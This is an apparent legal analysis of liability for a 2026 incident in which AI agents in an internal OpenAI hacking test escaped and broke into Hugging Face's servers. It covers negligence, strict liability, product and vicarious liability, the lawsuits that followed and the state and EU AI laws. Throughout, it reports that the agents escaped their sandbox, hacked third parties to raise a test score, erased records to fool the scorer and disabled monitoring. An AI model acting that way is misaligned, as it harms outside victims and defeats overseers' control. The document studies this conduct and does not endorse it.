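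Evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by disconnecting the package service weakens Hugging Face's argument that reasonable care would not have helped. Hugging Face could plead both negligence and strict liability, but the published evidence fits negligence better. Strict liability would matter more to someone harmed by a developer that had taken reasonable care.

The ultrahazardous-activity doctrine also wouldn't solve Hugging Face's difficulty in recovering its losses. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should apply the doctrine to advanced AI, but concedes that they have traditionally used it for injuries and property damage, not for financial loss or data theft. Before Hugging Face could recover for copied code, a court would have to extend the doctrine both to advanced AI and to these kinds of loss.

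The requirement that the activity be uncommon is a further obstacle. Ramakrishnan expects more and more developers to build models with dangerous abilities, which would make this requirement harder to meet. Whether it is met depends on how a court describes the activity. Developing AI models may well become common, but only a few companies run unreleased models on hacking tests with their safeguards removed, and a court could reasonably treat that as uncommon for some time.

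### The wild-animal analogy

Weil argues for strict liability because some risk remains even after a developer has taken reasonable care, and he compares developing advanced AI to keeping wild animals. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, similarly writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

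The owner of an escaped tiger is liable if it bites someone, however strong the cage was and even if the owner could not have predicted the tiger's route or victim. The comparison with wild animals suits AI agents in this respect, because their escapes are unpredictable in much the same way.

But a tiger is always a wild animal, whereas a model's danger depends on how the developer runs it. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol to customers with safeguards, while using a version without them in the July test. A court would therefore have to classify the developer's use of the model rather than the model itself.

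The rule for dogs may fit agents better. In many states, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous. A similar rule for agents would apply once a developer had seen a model break out of its environment. It would have covered OpenAI by 27 June, when responders investigated the first alert. But such a rule would give developers a reason not to look for breakouts, unless courts also counted what they should have known.

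### Whether fault is too hard to prove

Weil thinks fault is hard to prove partly because the developer controls the evidence. The victim must also establish what reasonable care means in training, testing and containing an advanced model, even though developers themselves can't verify whether a model will behave as intended.

Reasonable care is harder to define for training than for containment, because network engineers know how to disconnect a server but nobody knows how to guarantee through training that a model will never hack third parties. Ramakrishnan adds that courts can judge a developer by its policies, tests and decisions without understanding the model's inner workings, just as they can decide whether an employer trained its staff properly without relying on neuroscience.

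The developer's control of the evidence is a real obstacle for plaintiffs, but they can use discovery to get it, so the problem is mainly cost. Suppose an escaped agent causes $300,000 of damage to a small company, and proving the developer's carelessness would take $500,000 in lawyers' and experts' fees. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the company would lose money even if it won. Strict liability might make that claim worth bringing. Hugging Face has larger losses and a detailed public report from OpenAI, so it needs strict liability less.

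Strict liability would also simplify causation, because the developer could no longer argue that the agents would have found another way out. The claimant would only have to show that the dangerous activity, here the test, caused the harm, and without the test no agents would have been looking for a way out.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a doctor prescribed double the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. The ruling would help Hugging Face answer the argument about other exits, but California judges don't have to follow it, and a developer could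 still rebut the inference with evidence.

### Costs and benefits

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm from an activity while other people enjoy many of the benefits. Suppose a developer expects $100 million in profit from releasing a model. Other people would gain $300 million that the developer can't charge for, and accidents that reasonable care can't prevent would cost strangers $150 million. The release would leave society $250 million better off. Under negligence, the developer would pay nothing for those accidents and would release the model. Under strict liability, it would lose $50 million, so it would not release the model.

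He thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market similarly. Strict liability could also make developers restrict useful features. If a developer had to pay whenever someone harmed themselves using accurate information about medicine doses, it might train its model to refuse too many questions about medicine.

Misuse strengthens the objection. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and steals the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would blame the developer for offering good lessons, but a general rule of strict liability would make the developer liable for the theft. Limiting the rule to dangerous abilities would require deciding which abilities count as dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously plainly does, but the ability to find weaknesses in code is harder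 to classify because defenders also need it to repair them.

Weil's reply to the general objection is that if AI's benefits outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both. For benefits that a developer can't charge for, he has proposed subsidies such as grants, tax credits and prizes. According to Ramakrishnan, a general subsidy would not stop a developer from restricting a particular feature that might lead to lawsuits. Only a subsidy for offering that feature would do so, and no government is likely to design one for each of a model's many uses.

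They also disagree about whether courts can find an activity as a whole negligent. Weil observes that when a driver hits someone, courts ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether his trip was worth the risk to others. He expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a developer should have built a model at all.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts can ask whether a developer was negligent to release an AI system at all. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. She lost because such hits were rare, but one judge said that a club that can't play somewhere without substantial risk to others should not play there at all. Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has not accepted the risks of releasing an AI system that nobody can control. He is right that the law allows the question, though a jury can consider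 it only if the judge lets it.

### Why the objection is weaker for internal tests

Most of these examples involve a public release. A hacking test inside a company has no outside users to misuse the model, and no patients or students who would lose a useful service. The developer also keeps more of the benefit, because the results help it build and sell better models, while the strangers who bear the risk receive little.

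Suppose a test is worth $5 million to the developer and $1 million to the public, but exposes strangers to $8 million in expected losses despite reasonable care. The expected losses exceed the test's $6 million total value. Under negligence, if a court is unwilling to call the test itself careless, the developer can run it without paying for those losses. Strict liability would make the developer cancel the test or find a safer way to run it.

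If the public benefit were $4 million, the test would be worth running, since the total benefit of $9 million would exceed the $8 million in expected losses. Strict liability would still discourage the test, because the developer's own benefit is only $5 million. Ramakrishnan's objection therefore partly holds for safety tests, which can reveal dangers that matter to everyone. It is much weaker for tests of a model that the developer never intends to release.

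A subsidy is also more practical here. Governments can't easily reward every good use of a chatbot, but they can pay for a particular safety test or run it themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute does. Even without a subsidy, the developer gets part of a test's public value, because a well-tested model is less likely to lead to lawsuits after release.

Ramakrishnan also points out that courts generally refuse to apply strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. This doesn't protect a developer that uses its agent internally, because the developer is then the user. But his argument about bankruptcy applies to tests as much as to releases. A developer that would go bankrupt in either of two disasters has no financial reason under strict liability to prefer the smaller one, while under negligence extra precautions might save it from liability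 altogether.

A narrow rule covering physical harm from hacking tests in which the developer has weakened a model's safeguards seems defensible. A legislature would be better placed than a court to write the rule, and could extend it to the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion. The legislature would also have to define a weakened safeguard, or developers would leave a token one in place to avoid liability. The rule should not make testing so expensive that developers release models without it, though such a release would be strong evidence of negligence.

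### Product liability

Product liability makes a company pay for harm caused by defective goods it sells or distributes. Some defects affect a single item, such as a cracked bottle. A claim about an AI model would more likely allege a *design defect*, which affects every copy.

California has two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant proves that the design caused the harm, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible and affordable. This burden of proof would considerably help someone suing an AI developer, because the developer would have to justify its design with its own evidence.

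Courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The federal judge in *Garcia* treated a chatbot as one, and a Missouri appeals court did the same for a ride-hailing app in 2025. In 2023, a federal judge in California allowed product claims over some features of social media platforms, while a state judge there, hearing similar cases, held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue.

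Even if an AI model is a product, a developer that only uses it internally has not sold or distributed it. A car company whose prototype hits a pedestrian on the way to the test track may be liable for negligent driving, but it has not put the car on the market. The same applies to OpenAI's research model. GPT-5.6 Sol is less straightforward because OpenAI was selling the model, though not the version that left the test.

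Courts could widen product liability. California has already extended it from sales to leases, and to bystanders, but the companies in those cases were all supplying goods commercially. Ramakrishnan warns that dropping the requirement of commercial supply could have strange results, since product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who shared a free app built on a defective model might become liable along with the model's developer.

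The concept of a defect also fits these cases poorly. OpenAI's more obvious mistakes were in isolation and response, not in the model's design. A jury focused on whether the model should have been less persistent might overlook those mistakes.

The consumer-expectations test can be even worse for people injured by a product in someone else's hands, because it depends on what the buyer expects. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a company that had made fertiliser of the kind used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their product claim partly because they had not shown that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

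Product liability may still cover other companies involved in an escape, such as the supplier of defective sandbox software. It also suits some claims about agents that are sold. Yao would keep ordinary rules on defects and warnings for cases where a person uses an agent purely as a tool. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a stranger is not being used that way.

### The revised European directive

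The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles that software, including AI systems, is a product. The national rules implementing it are due to apply from 9 December 2026, and only to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after that date.

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it to others, which excludes internal use. Putting it into service means using it for the first time in the Union, in the course of a commercial activity, when nobody has yet placed it on the market. Read literally, this might cover a developer that ran an unreleased model for its own business in Paris. This reading would go further than American law, but courts may decide that the phrase covers only products supplied for someone else's use. Under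 either reading, a test run entirely in California seems unlikely to count as use in the Union.

The directive would do little to help a company like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. They can recover for death, injury, property damage, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used professionally. If an escaped agent wiped a server, a customer who lost family photographs might have a claim, but the company that owned the server would not.

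### Vicarious liability

Weil explains that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. Employers are liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work. The victim has to prove what the employee did wrong, but not that the employer was careless.

Vicarious liability requires a tort by the employee, and under current law an AI system can't commit one because it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty. Weil adds that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers those who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission, which he reads as referring to humans. If losses from an intrusion reach $5,000 within a year, the statute lets the victim of a human hacker sue for the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing it, which Hugging Face may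 be unable to recover in negligence.

Treating agents like employees would require a way to decide which of their acts are part of the job. Weil distinguishes wrongdoing in pursuit of the assigned task from wrongdoing for the model's own goals. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. On this view, OpenAI would probably have been liable, because its agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score on the test they had been given. It wouldn't matter whether they were looking for the answers or for a way to fool the scorer.

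OpenAI could object that it wanted an honest measurement and that cheating on the test defeated that purpose. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employer isn't liable for an employee's independent course of conduct if the employee doesn't intend it to serve any of the employer's purposes. California's rule is broader. In *Rodgers v. Kemper Construction* (1975), a contractor had to pay after two off-duty employees, who had been drinking at the building site, beat up another company's workers. The court asked whether such conduct was so unusual that it would be unfair to make the business bear the loss. Hacking is not that unusual for an agent whose developer trained it to persist at difficult tasks and then assigned it hacking tasks.

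Under this distinction, a developer would be liable if its model broke into a hospital to finish a task, but might not be if the model did so to gain power for itself, although the second model is far more dangerous. The developer would then have a reason to argue in court that its model had goals of its own. Weil mentions bills in Rhode Island and New York that would avoid this. Under them, if an AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and no user or intermediary was at fault, the developer would be liable however careful it had been.

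Ramakrishnan opposes vicarious liability mainly because it focuses on the model's conduct instead of the developer's. Suppose a developer supplies a model with an unreliable database, and as a result the model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. A court would have to ask whether the model was careless to rely on the database, when it would make more sense to ask whether the developer was careless to supply it. Comparing the model with a careful human often doesn't help, because many agents do work that no human does in the same way.

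These objections carry less weight for an agent that hacks a stranger. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts could identify conduct resembling an intentional tort without much conceptual difficulty. A developer also controls an agent it uses internally, as an employer controls an employee, but loses that control once it publishes a model for anyone to download. Vicarious liability therefore fits an internal escape better than most other harms from AI. It would still not cover every loss, because *Hamidi* limits claims against human intruders too, and a victim whose data the agent merely copied would also need a statute.

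### What a claimant must prove

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Whether the developer's care matters | Main obstacle after an internal escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, harm caused by the breach, and harm within the scope of liability | Yes | The developer holds the evidence; many financial losses don't count |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity meets the Restatement test, and its characteristic danger caused physical harm | Not once the activity qualifies | Better precautions might have removed the risk; data theft may not count as physical harm |
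| Product liability for a design defect, in California | The model is a product, the developer sold or distributed it, and its design caused physical harm; under the consumer-expectations test, also that it was less safe than consumers expect | Not formally, but under the risk-benefit test the developer must justify the design | The developer never sold or distributed the model |
| Vicarious liability, if the law were changed to cover AI | The agent did something that would be a tort for a human, in the course of its assigned work | No | Under current law an AI system can't commit a tort |

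## The 2026 lawsuits over escaped agents

By mid-November 2026, a legal nonprofit, the state of Florida, a coalition of four nonprofits and the state of California had sued over escaped agents. None of them is suing as the owner of computers that the agents entered. They mainly want courts to order developers to change how they train and test models. Only Florida's suit, which began as a case about ChatGPT, includes a negligence claim.

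| Plaintiff and defendants | Date and court | Main legal basis | What the plaintiff wants | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) against OpenAI | 29 September, San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition, based on the computer-access law | A ban on unauthorised access to other people's computers | OpenAI is contesting the suit |
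| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Suit 1 June, motion 28 September, circuit court in Highlands County | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | A temporary ban on developing new models without outside approval; penalties and damages | The motion was pending in mid-November |
| Four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | 12 November, San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition | A ban on more capable models | Complaint filed |
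| California against OpenAI | 16 November, San Francisco Superior Court | Public nuisance, unfair competition | An injunction, abatement of the nuisance, penalties | Complaint filed; OpenAI says the state has singled it out |

### Hugging Face's decision not to sue

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told CNN that the company did not want a legal fight. According to the Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he said that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. He also said that existing law should hold companies responsible for such mistakes.

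Hugging Face may have less reason to sue since Nvidia agreed in September to buy it. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so a suit would set its new subsidiary against an important customer. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided "somebody" had to act after Hugging Face indicated it wouldn't and Nvidia announced the purchase.

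Neither Delangue's remarks nor the sale of the company waived the claim. California generally allows three years to sue over damage to personal property, so Hugging Face could still decide to sue until July 2029. Other organisations may also have claims. According to International Business Times UK, California's complaint cites incidents involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

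### LASST and the computer-access law

LASST would almost certainly lose a negligence claim. It says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked it, and its only loss is staff time, which is pure economic loss. It therefore relies on two California statutes.

The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the Penal Code, makes it a crime to knowingly enter a computer system without permission, or to cause such an entry. It also covers taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant" such as a virus. The owner of the computer or data can sue for damages, including the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. Those damages would cover an investigation even if the agents had only read files, so a victim like Hugging Face could recover more under the statute than under negligence law after *Hamidi*.

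LASST can't sue under the computer-access law directly because it doesn't own the computers or data involved. Instead, it is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A plaintiff can treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful practice. But private plaintiffs can win only injunctions and restitution (the return of money or property the defendant took from them), not damages.

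Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property because of the practice. Bot Mutiny quotes LASST's complaint as saying its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to explain the intrusion to officials and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent more than 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy, and the court held that this was enough, provided the work served the association's existing mission and wasn't preparation for the lawsuit.

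That decision gives LASST a reasonable chance of getting past the first objection. OpenAI can reply that LASST explains the dangers of AI anyway, and that some of this work probably helped LASST prepare the suit. The insurer's policy also affected the association's own members, while OpenAI's agents attacked a company with no apparent connection to LASST.

### Whether OpenAI acted knowingly

The harder problem for LASST is showing that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI knew that it was running hacking agents, but it probably did not know before 20 July that they had entered Hugging Face's servers. In its complaint, California uses this late discovery as part of its case against the company. The delay is good evidence that OpenAI monitored its agents poorly, but it does little to show a knowing intrusion.

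LASST could argue that OpenAI knew enough, since it claims the company knew that hundreds of rogue agents were "running amok without proper safeguards" (Atkins 2026). By late June, responders knew that agents were misusing the package service. But knowing that an agent is likely to escape is different from knowing that it has entered someone else's computer. A person who releases a computer worm intends it to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to attack practice targets. LASST's case would be stronger if OpenAI's records showed that staff knew in May that agents were using Hugging Face users' access tokens and let them continue.

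LASST could also try to attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI. It maintains in its complaint that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*), and it quotes an agent that described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written that, a court might well treat OpenAI as knowing what the employee knew, but an AI agent is not legally an employee. AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not treat what a model wrote as something the company knew. It also applies to AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

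Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports a second argument that avoids this difficulty. LASST calls it "a fundamentally unfair business practice" for OpenAI to make outsiders bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. A practice can be unfair without being unlawful, and some California courts decide whether it is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether a precaution was worth taking.

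Even if LASST wins, little might change. Bot Mutiny quotes the main order that LASST wants, which would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. Violating an injunction can lead to heavy penalties, so the order would matter if staff saw an agent on somebody else's server and let it continue. But an agent that escaped through a careless setup while nobody was watching might not violate it. A more useful order would require specific precautions, such as offline tests or a time limit for stopping a run. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST also wants changes to what it calls unsafe development practices, which could include such precautions. OpenAI's spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

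### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

The nonprofits that sued on 12 November want much more. According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), they want an immediate order forbidding each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* names the nonprofits as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative.

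The nonprofits also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the companies violate California's public policies on safe frontier AI, public nuisances and unauthorised access to computers. They probably chose these policies because some California courts call a practice unfair only if it conflicts with a policy that lawmakers have already adopted. Like LASST, they say they diverted resources from other work, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

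The suit cites past escapes but is mainly about future catastrophes. Athrappully reports that the complaint cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, a developer could not pay damages for such a catastrophe, and the only effective remedy would be to prevent it.

A judge may still be reluctant to freeze the industry. California courts can decline to act under the Unfair Competition Law if an order would require them to make complex policy decisions that lawmakers or regulators are better placed to make. The judge would also have to define "more capable" for models that improve at some tasks and get worse at others. LASST's request is much easier to grant because it concerns conduct that is already illegal.

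The central allegation in the nonprofits' complaint, as quoted by CBS News, is that "there is no reliable method to control" the companies' systems. A developer sued for negligence could cite this to argue that the agents would have escaped anyway.

### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida filed its suit before the July intrusion. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that it seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The suit targets ChatGPT, so its negligence claim concerns OpenAI's conduct toward the public as the seller of a chatbot.

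Florida first raised the escapes in its 39-page motion of 28 September. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. The state also requested several orders about ChatGPT, including a ban on offering it to minors. According to National Law Review (2026), the state alleges in the motion that OpenAI's agents had carried out several dozen hacks by 25 September, including attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

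A private plaintiff seeking an injunction before trial normally has to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state argues it needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, because Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices expressly authorises injunctions.

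The requested order is weakly connected to the claim. If OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT's safety, a judge could order it to stop making the misleading statements. It is less obvious why those statements would justify controlling research in California on models that no Floridian has used. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models, and that policy should apply to the whole industry. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, court records showed the motion still pending in mid-November.

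Hindustan Times also reports that eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure those models are aligned with human values. Those suits concern what a released chatbot told its users, which raises different questions from an agent's escape.

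### California's public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include a polluted river and a blocked road. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in a special way. But public officials can sue on behalf of everyone and ask the court to order the defendant to abate (end or repair) the nuisance.

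California officials have used the law against large companies before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies had to help pay to remove the hazard, and officials did not have to prove which company's paint was on which wall.

In the OpenAI case, the California Attorney General alleges a continuing threat to "any computer or network connected to the internet". The state needs the threat to be continuing because there would be little left to abate if the danger had ended in July. OpenAI can point to its later safeguards, and the state will answer with the escape of 20 September. OpenAI can also argue that its agents entered the systems of a few organisations, not those of a whole community. The state has to persuade the judge that the risk itself interferes with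 the public, for example because it forces many people to spend money on protection. The state argues in its complaint that businesses and governments should not have to bear that cost.

The state's other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which does not require the Attorney General to show that anyone lost money. The complaint alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Because this claim concerns misleading statements, the state could win it without proving that OpenAI's precautions fell below reasonable care.

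International Business Times UK reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, so the total depends heavily on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face as a violation would give $3.5 million for that incident. The penalties for misleading statements could be much higher, because a judge might count each copy that reached the public. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, adds that the state also wants money that OpenAI made from the high-risk parts of its business. Neither the penalties nor this money would compensate Hugging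 Face.

### Allegations that overlap with negligence

Much of California's complaint reads like a negligence claim with the damages left out. LASST's allegations about weak supervision are similar.

| Allegation | How it would help a negligence claimant | What the claimant would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was foreseeable (California) | A careful developer would have guarded against it | The loss is of a kind that negligence law compensates |
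| OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (California) | Isolation was inadequate | A better barrier was worth its cost and would probably have held |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped (California) | Monitoring or response was inadequate | Acting on the signs would have prevented some of the loss |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies (California) | The company thought the precautions practical | Reasonable care required as much as the policies did |
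| OpenAI disabled safeguards and then supervised the agents poorly (LASST) | Removing one protection called for more care elsewhere | Closer supervision was affordable and would have stopped the agents in time |

A judge in a public nuisance case weighs the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct. This resembles the test for reasonable care, but the judge considers the effect on the public as a whole. A victim suing in negligence needs a finding about a particular precaution and the victim's own loss. So a ruling that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance would not decide whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty, or whether copying secret code counts as property damage.

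Specific findings of fact could be more useful. Suppose California wins at trial and the judge finds that OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were evading their restrictions and carelessly let them continue. If that finding was necessary to the judgment, Hugging Face could ask a later court to treat it as settled, because OpenAI had already had its chance to dispute it. If the state lost on the same point, Hugging Face could still try to prove that fact, because the company was not a party to the first case.

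If LASST lost on the word "knowingly", that would not weaken a negligence claim. Even if a judge found that OpenAI did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face, a claimant could still argue that a careful developer would have known.

Early rulings will settle less. In deciding Florida's motion, the judge would only predict who is likely to win, and that view would not bind a court in California. One California trial judge's legal ruling does not bind another, so developers could rely only on a published appeal decision. A judge, not a jury, decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law, so California's suit may lead to written reasons about OpenAI's precautions but would not show how jurors would judge them.

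The parties may also settle, and companies usually settle without admitting fault. A settlement would leave Hugging Face with no findings to use. But if OpenAI has to hand over its alert histories and internal messages before a settlement, and some become public, a later claimant could use them to plead a much more specific case.

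## What statutes require and how they affect a negligence claim

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models, but none gives the victim of an escaped agent a right to sue. Each state's attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcement. In a negligence case, the laws can still affect how a jury judges the developer's care, and a legislature that regulates AI can also limit or abolish the negligence claim.

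### What the three state laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. SB 315 takes effect the same day, with some duties delayed until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

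SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, among them its response to serious incidents and catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

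SB 53 therefore covers internal use, but it sets no minimum for isolation or monitoring. Its cybersecurity item covers protecting a model's weights from theft, not protecting outsiders from the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects and requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. So far, this is still a duty to have a plan and follow it, rather than to reach a given level of safety. Similarly, a rule could require a restaurant to post a cleaning schedule and keep to it without requiring it to keep its meat below 5°C.

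Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to read the logs of hacking tests once a week. The state can seek a penalty if they skip a week. But the developer has followed its framework if staff read the logs every Monday, even if an agent spends Tuesday to Sunday inside a stranger's network. OpenAI may have been in a similar position in July because its policy on safeguards during development was narrow.

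Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a developer follows its plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of SB 53 supports its point.

Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report. A report that listed broken promises about containment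 could help a claimant. But the auditor mainly checks compliance, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define as any of these events:

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
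- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain conduct by a model, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. On the natural reading, a developer would not have to report an agent that destroyed $900 million of data without deceiving the developer or hurting anyone.

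OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53, and the same would be true under the other two laws. The intrusion injured nobody, and nothing published suggests a loss near $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's agents evaded its network controls, but going through a package service is closer to picking a lock than to deceiving anyone. Some agents tried to erase records, mainly to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI could also argue that this happened during an evaluation, but that argument is weaker because the evaluation was designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, not deception of OpenAI. California could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's finding in October that agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring comes closer to requiring a report, at least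 if any agent had done so by deception.

The deadlines also differ. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If the misuse that OpenAI's responders identified on 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before agents entered Hugging Face's production servers. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, one day after they entered.

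Even a prompt report might not have helped Hugging Face, because it would have gone to the state. All three laws exempt these reports from public-records requests, and none contains a general duty to warn owners whose computers an agent has entered. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act comes closer than the American laws to requiring a level of safety, because developers must reduce the risk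 and not just follow their own plans. But it sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives more detail but leaves developers to propose their own limits.

The EU's reporting threshold is also lower. Serious harm to property can count as a serious incident, and the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify. But the Act excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI may therefore have had to report the role in the attack of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but not the role of its unreleased research model.

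The AI Act does not give victims a right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so a negligence claim in Europe still depends on national law.

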